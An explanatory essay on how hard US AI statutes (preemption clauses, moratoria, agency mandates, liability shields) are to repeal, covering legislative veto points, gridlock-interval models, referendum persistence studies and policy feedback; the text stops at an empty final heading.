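# Which AI laws are hard to reverse, and when blocking a bill beats repealing it

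## Four kinds of AI statute and how a law is passed, blocked or repealed

Some statutes, the laws that legislatures pass, disappear within a few years, while others stay in force for decades after the politicians who voted for them have lost office. In the United States, a statute stays in force until a later statute repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it reaches an expiry date written into it. Congress and many state legislatures are now considering laws on artificial intelligence (AI). The groups that lobby them include companies, consumer organizations and people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Each group has limited money and staff, and has to decide how to divide these between stopping bills it considers harmful and helping to pass bills it wants.

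That decision depends largely on how much better it is to stop a harmful bill now than to repeal it later. If repeal were easy, a group could let a doubtful bill pass, watch its effects, and return to the legislature with evidence. When repeal is nearly impossible, the last vote before enactment matters far more. It also matters more for good bills, because their opponents will find them just as hard to repeal.

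### The path of a federal bill

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill in Congress. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents. The House referred it that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

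Many bills never get past committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. The chair, always a member of the majority party, picks which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill can stop it without a vote by leaving it off the schedule.

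A bill that clears committee still needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders generally control in the House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Most bills that reach the floor pass under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote of the members voting. For most others, the Rules Committee, which often acts for the leadership, proposes the terms of debate, and a simple majority can pass the bill.

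The Senate has no rule that lets a simple majority end debate on an ordinary bill. Senators who oppose one can therefore filibuster, which means threatening to talk or delay until the majority gives up. The remedy is a cloture vote to limit debate, and it usually takes three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 votes when all 100 seats have an occupant. (Some budget measures follow separate rules and can pass with a simple majority.)

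Both chambers must also agree to identical text. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on their own draft AI bill, which would put a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If each chamber passed its own version, the two would have to trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to settle on one. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds. All of this must happen within a single two-year Congress. The present one ends in early January 2027, and any bill unfinished by then must start again.

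Political scientists call each stage at which a person or body can stop a bill a veto point. A repeal bill must get past all of them. Congress tried to create a shorter route with the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which let the president cancel individual spending items and tax breaks after signing the law that contained them. President Clinton cancelled a provision worth about $2.6 billion in Medicaid funds to New York State, along with a tax benefit for owners who sold food-processing companies to farmers' cooperatives. Those who stood to lose sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The majority treated each cancellation as a partial repeal and quoted *INS v. Chadha* (1983): "repeal of statutes, no less than enactment, must conform with Art. I", the article of the Constitution that sets out how a bill becomes law. A president therefore cannot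 repeal a statute alone, even with Congress's permission.

Passing a law and repealing it involve the same hurdles, but once the law is enacted, its opponents are the ones who must clear them. While an ordinary bill is pending, 41 senators can stop it. To repeal it after it becomes law, those 41 need 19 more senators, a majority of the House and a president willing to sign. If the president vetoes the repeal, they need 67 senators and 290 representatives, assuming everyone votes. The law's supporters, meanwhile, need only 41 senators to block repeal. Political scientists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of existing policies that no coalition has enough votes to change. Having no law at all can also fall within that range, in which case it continues by default.

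Bullock (2026) observes in *Congress Should Do Something* that state AI laws have so far been much easier to pass than federal ones. They are probably easier to undo as well, and the one large test so far, in Colorado, supports this.

### Four kinds of provision

Preemption clauses, moratoria, agency mandates and liability shields are better understood as types of provision than as types of bill, because a single AI bill often contains several of them.

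A preemption clause in a higher government's law overrides laws made by a lower one. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft, would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later reworked the draft into the FRONTIER Act.

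Federal preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and leaves states free to be stricter, while a ceiling forbids them to go beyond the national rule. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a ceiling for food labels, where Congress wrote tough national requirements and let the states enforce them but not change them. A floor that is too low is easier to fix than a ceiling that is too low, because any state can pass stricter rules within its own borders, whereas only Congress can raise a ceiling, by the route just described. A strict ceiling may still protect people better than a weak floor, so knowing which one a clause sets is not enough to judge whether the clause is good or bad.

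A moratorium is a ban, usually for a set period, on an activity or on making or enforcing rules about it. In June 2026, New York's legislature voted for a one-year moratorium on permits for new large data centers, which house the computers that run AI (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).

An agency mandate creates a public body or orders an existing one to do something. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI systems, had no statutory basis, and the June draft would have given it one.

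A liability shield protects a class of people or firms from lawsuits. The same draft would have extended a 2015 law through fiscal 2035 that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. This shield is narrow, and a law protecting developers from lawsuits over harm their models cause would be much more contentious.

Three of the four kinds were thus in a single 269-page text. Bundling affects the choice between blocking and repealing because the president and each chamber, in its final vote, must accept or reject a bill as a whole. A group that dislikes one clause may therefore have to oppose several that it likes. Committee members can still remove a clause in markup, and a later Congress can repeal one section and keep the rest.

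### Undoing a law without repealing it

Repeal removes a statute entirely. Legislatures, officials and judges can weaken one in several other ways, and opponents of a law often settle for these.

Colorado's lawmakers used two of these methods. In 2024 the state passed an AI Act that placed broad duties on those who build or use AI systems for "consequential" decisions, such as decisions about housing, employment and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and called a special session in August 2025 to consider amendments. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that legislators could not agree on any, but did agree to postpone the Act's start date to June 30, 2026. Unlike repeal or amendment, delay doesn't require legislators to settle what the law should become. By July 2026, according to Bullock, another statute, SB 189, had replaced the Act with less onerous requirements rather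 than simply repealing it.

Defunding a law takes away its money but leaves its text in place. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, but an authorization only permits the funding. Congress provides the money in separate appropriations acts, mostly a year at a time, and can leave an item out. Presidents have also tried to withhold money that Congress had appropriated. Justice Scalia, who dissented in the line-item veto case, named Grant, Franklin Roosevelt, Truman and Nixon among those who claimed the authority to do so. Scalia thought letting a president cancel a spending item was scarcely different from letting the president decide whether to spend the money. The majority disagreed because only cancellation changed the text of a law.

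Officials can also decline to enforce a statute or enforce it half-heartedly. Bullock worries about this in the federal draft, since the Commerce Department would run the new audit program and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. Bullock would still want the powers enacted, because officials could use them after a later change of mind without a new act of Congress. For the same reason, opponents who rely on a law going unenforced risk seeing it enforced later.

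A court can strike a statute down, which is the most final substitute for repeal when the ground is constitutional. The Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act after two years, and the justices said that a procedure like it would require a constitutional amendment. But opponents of a law cannot count on having a constitutional argument.

These substitutes work better on some of the four kinds of provision than on others. An agency needs a budget and willing staff, so a hostile Congress or administration can leave its mandate largely unenforced without amending the statute. Preemption clauses and liability shields need neither. A company facing a state rule or a lawsuit raises the provision as a defense, and the judge applies it whether or not Congress or the administration still supports it. Defunding and non-enforcement therefore have little effect on these two kinds, and weakening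 or removing them requires amendment, repeal, an expiry date or a successful legal challenge.

Congress can also preempt state laws, which leaves them on the books but without effect. If the federal clause lapses after three years, as the one in the June draft would have, the state law would presumably apply again unless the state had repealed it in the meantime.

### Two things called a moratorium

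In 2025 "the AI moratorium" meant a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. It was a preemption clause with no federal rules to replace the state laws. The Senate rejected it that July by 99 votes to 1.

By the summer of 2026, "moratorium" more often meant a halt to data center construction. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order that stopped new large data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect its environment and electricity grid (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes it as the first statewide halt in the country. Maine's legislature had approved one earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in fourteen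 states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers, though most of the restrictions in force are local.

The 2025 proposal would have freed AI companies from state rules, while the New York order restrains builders. A person can consistently oppose one and support the other, so a poll or headline about "a moratorium on AI" means little unless it is clear which kind is meant. When a ban on state regulation expires, states may act again but still have to pass or enforce laws, whereas developers can apply for permits the day after a building halt ends. New York's halt is also easier to undo than a statute because it rests on an executive order, which a governor can withdraw without the legislature.

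### Who has to choose

In debates over AI legislation, safety advocates are people and organizations who want laws to reduce severe risks from the most advanced AI systems, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode AI and many researchers at policy institutes. Consumer and child-safety groups often side with them for their own reasons.

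They disagree about federal legislation. When the June draft appeared, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake" and that the bill would turn the floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. The consumer group Public Citizen rejected the draft outright in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Bullock, a self-described "AI safety guy" at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft's federal framework was the best anyone had proposed, but that the draft as written would do more harm than good. The preemption would have applied to state laws written in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and might have kept a 2026 framework in place indefinitely.

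Much of this disagreement is about the status quo. Carson regards the states as a backstop that has worked while Congress stalled, so blocking a federal bill preserves something worth having. Bullock has less faith in the status quo. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, a power designed for other purposes, and in effect forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw a model from public use. Bullock argues that without a statute, the executive branch will keep improvising like this. If that is right, blocking federal bills also does harm for each year it continues.

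The draft could also be revised instead of being blocked or passed as it stood. Seven weeks after it came out, its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act with much narrower preemption, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the change won over Public Knowledge, another of the draft's critics. Bullock and Encode also praised the new version in *What They're Saying*, a release from Trahan's office, though both still wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. A sponsor chooses whom to quote, so the release is poor evidence of how advocates as a whole divide, but it does suggest that a credible threat to oppose a bill can improve it.

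Opponents of regulation face the same choice in reverse. A company that dislikes audits wants to block an audit requirement before it becomes law, and to pass a federal ceiling that later majorities will struggle to repeal. NetChoice, a technology industry group, backed the June effort in general but asked for changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". In the states, opponents have had some success both before and after bills pass. Critics of Colorado's AI law lost the vote in 2024 but then had the law delayed and later replaced. That same year in California, opponents of SB 1047, a bill aimed at extreme risks from AI, won a veto from Governor Gavin Newsom, and by early 2026 the state had a light-touch transparency law in force instead.

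## Why laws outlast the majorities that passed them

A federal law can stay in force for decades without anyone campaigning to keep it, because repeal takes more votes than the law's opponents usually have, and most legislators and voters stop thinking about a law soon after it passes. Some laws also acquire organized defenders, and these last even longer.

### The gridlock interval

The standard account of how voting rules protect existing policy comes from the political scientist Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill in Congress is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that completes a simple majority. He calls the member who casts that decisive vote the "pivot".

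Imagine 100 senators placed along a scale of AI policy from 1 to 100, one at each whole number. A policy at 1 puts no constraint on developers, and a policy at 100 is very strict. Each senator votes for whichever of two policies is closer to their own position, and a bill needs 60 votes to pass.

If the current policy is at 40, the 60 senators at 41 to 100 want a stricter one and have enough votes to pass it. If it is at 41, only 59 senators want it stricter, which is one vote too few. Similarly, 60 senators want to loosen a policy at 61, but only 59 want to loosen one at 60. Policies from 41 to 60 therefore cannot be changed in either direction, and this range is called the gridlock interval.

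If every senator moves *d* points toward strictness, perhaps after a serious accident, the interval moves too, and runs from 41 + *d* to 60 + *d*. A law at 55 stays stuck until 41 + *d* exceeds 55, so until *d* exceeds 14. Even then the law barely moves. After a shift of 15 points, the pivotal senator is at 56 and will reject anything beyond 57, because the existing law at 55 would be closer. The law can therefore move at most 2 points, although the average senator has moved 15, to 65.5.

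A 15-point shift is large. In 1980 the Republicans gained 12 Senate seats, more than either party had gained since 1958. Even if all 12 newcomers had wanted to tighten a law that their predecessors wanted to leave alone or loosen, the shift would have been three votes too small.

The president's veto widens the interval. If a president opposes any tightening, supporters of stricter rules need 67 senators to override the veto (and two-thirds of the House, which this example leaves out). Only 66 senators want to tighten a policy at 34, so the interval begins at 34 instead of 41. A president who opposes any loosening extends the other end in the same way.

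| Votes needed | Policies that are stuck | Shift toward strictness needed to tighten a law at 55 | Shift toward leniency needed to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 either way | 41 to 60 | 15 points | 6 points |
| 67 to tighten, 60 to loosen | 34 to 60 | 22 points | 6 points |
| 60 to tighten, 67 to loosen | 41 to 67 | 15 points | 13 points |
| 51 either way | 50 to 51 | 6 points | none |

A law at 55 is already on the strict side of the middle, so it is easier to loosen than to tighten in every row. How well it resists change depends on how far it is from the pivots.

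The interval protects the absence of a law just as well. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, but developers still face state laws, lawsuits and export controls. Suppose that these together amount to a policy at 45. Fifty-five senators would like a stricter federal rule and 44 would like to remove some of the existing constraints, but neither group has the 60 votes it needs. The same split would keep a federal statute at 45 in place. The arithmetic is also the same for a preemption clause, a moratorium, an agency mandate and a liability shield. Veto points alone therefore give no reason to expect one kind of AI law to be harder to reverse than another, or laws to be harder to reverse than decisions not to legislate.

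A change of president can quickly unblock a policy. George H. W. Bush vetoed family-leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Congress failed to override him. Bill Clinton signed one in February 1993, about two weeks after taking office. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use family leave under a hostile president as a textbook example of gridlock. According to the slides, moderate policies are hard to change, but when policy does change, it often changes dramatically. The same pattern holds in the imaginary Senate. If the existing policy were at 1, the pivotal senator at 41 would accept any replacement up to 80, so a majority could move policy straight to the middle of the scale.

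In Krehbiel's account, gridlock does not end when one party controls both Congress and the White House, because the party still has to win over the pivots. Winning coalitions are usually bipartisan for the same reason. George Tsebelis extended the reasoning to other countries in *Veto Players* (2002), arguing that policy becomes harder to change as more players have to consent and as their preferences move further apart. A second chamber that always agrees with the first adds no stability.

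Real bills cover many subjects at once, so a single scale is a simplification. A more practical weakness is that the Senate sets its own 60-vote requirement and can change it. According to the law review article *Lasting Legislation*, any rules governing Congress's procedure are weak, and only Congress enforces them. Senate majorities dropped the 60-vote requirement for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. If a future majority did the same for legislation, the interval in the example would run only from 50 to 51, and a law at 55 could be loosened immediately. Most state legislatures have no filibuster, which is one reason Colorado could replace its AI Act within about two years.

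### Voting with the next status quo in mind

In Krehbiel's model, legislators compare two policies and choose the one closer to what they want. Real legislators also consider what will happen if they later change their minds. A policy adopted today stays in place next year unless legislators agree on a replacement, so they may reject a change they currently prefer.

Suppose two legislators must both agree before a rule on testing AI models can be adopted or repealed. The rule is worth 1 to the more skeptical legislator this year. There is an even chance that by next year the tests will be obsolete and the rule will be worth −4 to the skeptic, while the other legislator still wants it and vetoes repeal. Agreeing now therefore brings the skeptic a gain of 1 and an expected loss of 2. By refusing, the skeptic gives up only this year's gain, because the two can adopt the rule next year if they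 still agree. The skeptic therefore refuses, and both go without a rule they currently want. If the rule expired after a year, the skeptic would accept it.

In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) model the general case with two players who repeatedly choose between two policies. Their preferences change between rounds, and the existing policy stays unless both vote to replace it. In a single vote, a player supports the new policy whenever its benefit is above zero. When votes repeat, the benefit must exceed a threshold that is usually not zero. This threshold depends on what the player expects to want in future rounds when the two disagree, because the status quo settles the outcome only in those rounds. Players with almost identical preferences can therefore vote as if they strongly disagreed, and if they care enough about the future, they may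 never change the policy.

The effect runs in both directions. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* gives the example of a left-leaning legislator who agrees that the economy needs a tax cut but opposes it for fear that the tax will never be restored, and a right-leaning one who opposes a necessary tax rise for fear that it will never be reversed. A supporter of AI audits might likewise refuse to suspend a burdensome audit requirement for a year for fear that it will never be reinstated.

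Requiring larger majorities increases this inertia because more legislators have to agree and each becomes more reluctant to do so. Using a later version of the model, *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) found that this reluctance also grows when conditions are volatile and when legislators expect future colleagues to be polarized. The paper concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much inertia checks and balances cause. AI policy is both volatile and contentious, so the true gridlock interval is probably wider than a count of current preferences suggests.

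Legislators who worry about being stuck with a law may still accept one that looks easy to repeal. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) uses a related model to show that legislators may even choose a policy that is always worse for everyone, because its defects will make both sides more willing to repeal it later. This happens when the two sides are moderately far apart. Sides that are close will agree on when to repeal a good policy, while sides that are very far apart will not agree to repeal even a bad one. The article quotes the conservative commentator Jim Manzi, who objected in 2008 that a carbon tax would most likely be "a one-way door".

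The real-world evidence for this second model is weak. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have preferred President Obama's 2015 power-plant regulations to a carbon tax because the regulations would be easier to undo. But an agency can withdraw any regulation, efficient or not, without going back to Congress, so the example doesn't show whether the regulations were easier to undo because they were badly designed or because they weren't statutes. Their other American case is the Dodd–Frank Act, the financial law of 2010. The House voted 233 to 186 in 2017 to undo much of it, but the bill never passed the Senate, and Congress passed narrower changes the next year instead.

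The basic point about bargaining is more certain than these cases. It is harder to win votes for a permanent law, because the people whose consent a sponsor needs will ask for more if they cannot reverse the decision. A group that insists on a durable AI law may have to accept a weaker one, or none.

### Fading attention

Policies also last where a simple majority could reverse them, so voting thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. The most direct evidence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 state policies that had gone to referendums in the United States since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing.

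Popular measures are more likely both to pass and to last, so the survival of passed measures in general is weak evidence of what passage itself achieved. Comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed avoids this problem. Small accidents of turnout or campaigning can decide a nearly tied vote, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike, and any large difference in what happens to them afterwards is probably due to the result. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

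Freitas-Groff reports in *How long do policy changes matter* that just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed within the next few years or decades, after which the gap between the two groups changed little.

A narrowly blocked policy was absent a century later about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for one that narrowly passed. Winning the close vote therefore tripled opponents' chance of being free of the policy in the long run. Even so, about 40% of blocked policies were in force a century later, so opponents' victories were less secure than their defeats. The early part of this pattern appears in local governments, where places that barely rejected a land-preservation referendum went on to pass about 0.28 more such measures than places that barely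 approved one, according to *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023).

Freitas-Groff argues that interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then falls back to its usual level, so few people still care enough to collect signatures or draft a bill, whether to repeal the measure or to try again to pass it. Consistent with this, measures showed less persistence if they had attracted more news coverage before the campaign or directly affected more people. A measure's estimated importance and projected cost made no visible difference, so the laws that survived were not just trivial ones that nobody had reason to repeal. The study also found no sign that voters came to like a policy after living with it.

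The few people who decide what to propose therefore have a lot of influence. Freitas-Groff estimates that successfully proposing a policy affects later law about 50% more than passing one already on the ballot, because the subject might not have come up otherwise.

If the same holds for AI legislation, a preemption clause that governors and attorneys general complain about every year is more likely to come up for another vote than an obscure exemption in the same statute. The extension of the 2015 cyber-threat law in the 269-page June draft could last a long time because few people would remember it.

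These percentages do not transfer directly to an AI bill in Congress. Hundred-year outcomes exist only for votes held in the early twentieth century, and the sample has too few measures on any one subject to show whether technology policy behaves differently. Broadly popular measures would more often have passed later anyway, and in Freitas-Groff's simulations, passage made about 25% less difference after a century when support was above 55%. In some states, including California, legislators generally need voters' approval to repeal a law passed by initiative, which may make such laws more durable than ordinary statutes.

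Freitas-Groff also found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation by Congress and the states. But bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Voters in a referendum decide on a fixed text, whereas the sponsors of an AI bill can return with a lower penalty or a higher size threshold. A defeat in Congress may therefore be less complete than a defeat at the ballot box, even if the original bill never comes back.

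The half-life of the effect was about 50 years, while charities that estimate the value of political campaigns often assume that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks they should use much longer periods, but cautions that a policy can stop mattering while it is still in force. This caveat is important for AI, because a testing requirement written for 2026 models could be irrelevant by 2036 even if no one repeals it.

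### Federal programs and major repeals

Studies of the federal government have found more change. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending outright, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. At those rates, about a tenth of programs would end within the decade, and between a third and two-fifths would end or change substantially.

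Programs were most likely to be terminated after a change of party control. Terminations jumped in the first year of the Reagan administration, when Republicans had taken the Senate and gained House seats, and again with the new conservative majority of the 1990s. A large ideological gap between the Congress that created a program and the current one also raised the risk.

After about ten years the programs became steadily safer, partly because interest groups and officials had built up around them by then. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said about 15% of programs die within 20 years.

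This is faster than in the referendum study, where only about a fifth of passed measures were gone after a hundred years. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Most programs need regular funding, while a ban or a legal standard does not. Berry, Burden and Howell also counted changes that left a program in existence, whereas Freitas-Groff counted a policy as present if some version of it remained. The program figures are therefore a better guide to the prospects of a new AI office than of a preemption clause.

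In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (2015), Ragusa and Birkhead examine when Congress repeals its major laws. No official list of repeals exists, so they compiled one for 1877 to 2012 from newspapers and historical reference works. They then estimated how long laws last using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Repeals came in bursts and were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had come to power after a long time in the minority.

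Each condition had a larger effect when the other was present. When the Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after decades as the "permanent minority", a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity roughly tripled the predicted probability of repeal (a 208% increase). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity had no effect. The Republican Congresses of 1995 to 2000 repealed several major laws, including parts of the Glass–Steagall Act, a 1933 banking law.

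The gridlock model leaves out the grievances of a party long out of power. The party's members have spent years promising to repeal particular laws, so they renew attention to those laws after it has faded. But the sample covers only repeals that newspapers and historians thought important, which makes such partisan battles look more typical than they are. Even when the probability of repeal triples, it starts so low that most laws survive. Taxes were among the laws Congress repealed most often, and it frequently repealed wartime statutes soon after the war, so some repeals had little to do with partisan grievances.

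The two research teams differ on when the risk is greatest. Berry and Howell describe the first decade as the most dangerous for a program. According to Patashnik, Ragusa and Birkhead's later book finds that a law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it. Both can be right, because appropriators can cut a young program almost at once, while the opponents of a major statute usually have to wait until they control Congress and the presidency. For a federal AI law enacted in 2027, the second pattern would put the greatest risk of repeal in the mid-2030s, after at least two presidential elections.

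Patashnik reports that Ragusa and Birkhead also found that a law passed by one party alone is more likely to be repealed than one passed with the same number of votes drawn from both. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and if it passed with support from both parties, neither would have much reason to campaign on repealing it. That would help keep in place both its audit rules and any preemption its critics dislike.

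The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, passed without Republican votes and was an obvious target for repeal. Soon after Republicans won the House in 2010, UChicago News suggested that programs from Obama's first two years were the most likely to go. Republicans in Congress held more than fifty symbolic repeal votes over the next six years. In 2017 they controlled both chambers and the White House but still failed to remove most of the law. Ragusa and Birkhead (2020) argue in *Congress in Reverse* that they failed because the party was not united on the issue. Congress did get rid of some important parts, including the penalty for going without insurance and a tax on expensive health plans.

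### Binding later legislatures

Under traditional American doctrine, a majority cannot use an ordinary statute to forbid later legislatures from repealing its laws. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

In the Affordable Care Act, Congress created a board to restrain Medicare spending and tried to make the board hard to abolish. The act gave Congress one opportunity to abolish it, in 2017, under a special procedure that required three-fifths majorities. Congress let the opportunity pass and then abolished the board in 2018 with an ordinary law. A clause in an AI statute that required a supermajority for repeal would probably be just as easy to ignore.

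The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2002 that the doctrine against binding later legislatures has no good constitutional basis. They pointed out that legislatures already restrict their successors in other ways, such as by spending money that later taxpayers must repay. Courts have kept the doctrine, but legislatures can still constrain their successors in practice. If the government signs a long contract with a company, a later Congress can change the policy, but the government may still owe damages.

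Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs took this further in a 2015 article on political entrenchment. A party can protect its policies by changing who votes, how districts are drawn or which groups have the means to organize, and it can design a program so that people come to depend on it. All of these methods make repeal less likely without removing the formal power to repeal. The drafters of an AI law will do more to help it survive through their choices about money, contracts and beneficiaries than by declaring it permanent.

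### Shortcuts past the filibuster

Two federal procedures let a simple majority of the Senate undo some policies. They make some kinds of law easier to reverse than others, a difference the basic gridlock model doesn't include.

Budget reconciliation dates from 1974. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster it. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not affect the budget, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its purpose. The Senate then needs 60 votes to keep the provision.

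In 2017, Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act through reconciliation. The last version failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. That December, a tax bill also passed through reconciliation reduced the penalty for lacking insurance to zero. Congress could use reconciliation to remove the penalty because the penalty raised revenue, but could not easily have used it to remove the law's rules on what insurers must cover.

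The same division applies to AI laws. A majority could use reconciliation to cancel a tax credit for data centers or a standing fund for an AI agency. It would struggle to repeal a liability shield or a preemption clause that way, because neither has much direct effect on the federal budget. Sponsors of the 2025 ban on state AI laws faced the same obstacle when trying to pass it, so they rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money to fit it into a reconciliation bill. The Senate then rejected the ban.

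The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel regulations, the rules that agencies write under powers Congress has given them. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, and members then have roughly 60 working days to introduce a resolution cancelling it. The Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority after limited debate. The House must also pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

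Presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after a change of president. A new Congress gets another chance to cancel rules submitted in about the last 60 working days of the previous session. Before 2017, Congress had used the act successfully only once, against a workplace-injury rule in 2001. In 2017 and 2018 it cancelled 16 rules.

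Once a rule is cancelled, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same form", even as a new rule, unless a later statute specifically authorizes it. It is unclear how different a new rule has to be, which may deter an agency from trying to write one. In the Senate of the earlier example, 51 votes would be enough to remove an AI audit rule, but restoring it would take 60.

Suppose Congress ordered an agency to set audit standards for frontier models by regulation. Repealing the order would require overcoming the filibuster, but a simple majority could use the Congressional Review Act to cancel new standards, which would then be difficult to replace. Rules finished early in a presidential term avoid this risk, although the agency could still withdraw them. The act also does not apply to requirements written into the statute itself, including a preemption clause that takes effect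 without further rules. If one bill combined such a clause with an audit program that depended on later rules, a change of government could remove the audits and leave the preemption.

### Parliamentary systems and the European Union

The obstacles to repeal differ between constitutions. In Britain, a government with a reliable majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any statute, and the House of Lords can usually delay it by only about a year. In 2011, Parliament passed a law that required a two-thirds vote of the Commons for most early elections. In 2019, it got around that requirement with a short act that needed only a simple majority, and in 2022 it repealed the 2011 law.

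Veto points protect an AI statute less in such a system, and its survival depends more on inattention. In Freitas-Groff's small sample of referendums outside the United States, persistence was similar to that in American states, so inattention may protect laws quite well. A British opponent of an AI bill still has a better chance of seeing it repealed than an American opponent does, provided the next government puts repeal on its agenda.

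The European Union is closer to the American case, with an additional obstacle at the start. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, including repeals. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then both approve. In the Council this normally takes 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. National governments that dislike the EU's AI Act of 2024 can press the Commission for changes but cannot introduce a repeal bill. When pressure to postpone some of the act's requirements grew in 2025, the formal process could begin only with a proposal from the Commission, which came that November.

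## How a law gains defenders or loses them after it passes

People whose income or safety depends on a law have a reason to keep watching it after most voters lose interest. Political scientists call the effect of an existing law on the politics of keeping or removing it "policy feedback." E. E. Schattschneider, who studied how Congress wrote the 1930 tariff, summed up the idea in 1935 as "new policies create a new politics."

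People who benefit from a law hire staff, build things, sign contracts and sometimes form an association to protect their gains. People who bear its costs may organize too. When the law next comes up for a vote, legislators hear from groups that had less at stake, or did not exist, when it passed.

Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War gained defenders as Congress made them more generous. More veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pension laws. The Bureau of Pensions became one of the largest federal agencies and supported expanding the pensions further. But politicians also used the pensions to reward their supporters. Theda Skocpol, who tells this history in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), argues that this patronage later weakened support for a general old-age pension.

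### Commitments that are costly to undo

Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* gave the standard account of policy feedback. Some feedback comes through resources and incentives. A public pension, for instance, gives retired people money and free time, which make it easier to take part in politics. Some comes through what people learn from a law about their own standing, such as whether officials treat them as having earned a benefit. People also make long-term commitments because of a law, and these can make any alternative much more expensive than it was at the start. Pierson calls this a lock-in effect.

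Paul Pierson's 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* illustrates how a program's age can make it harder to cut. American Social Security pays today's retirees out of today's workers' contributions. Moving to private savings accounts would force one generation to pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. Reagan left the basic structure alone. Britain's earnings-related state pension had started only in 1978, so few people had built up large claims by the time Thatcher's government cut it back in 1986. Thatcher also faced fewer veto points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age.

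Cutting an established program takes a lot from a group that knows it is losing and gives a little to everyone else, the reverse of what passing it usually did. Pierson therefore expected cutting programs to be harder than expanding them, even for leaders who had won elections by promising cuts.

### How investment changes the next vote

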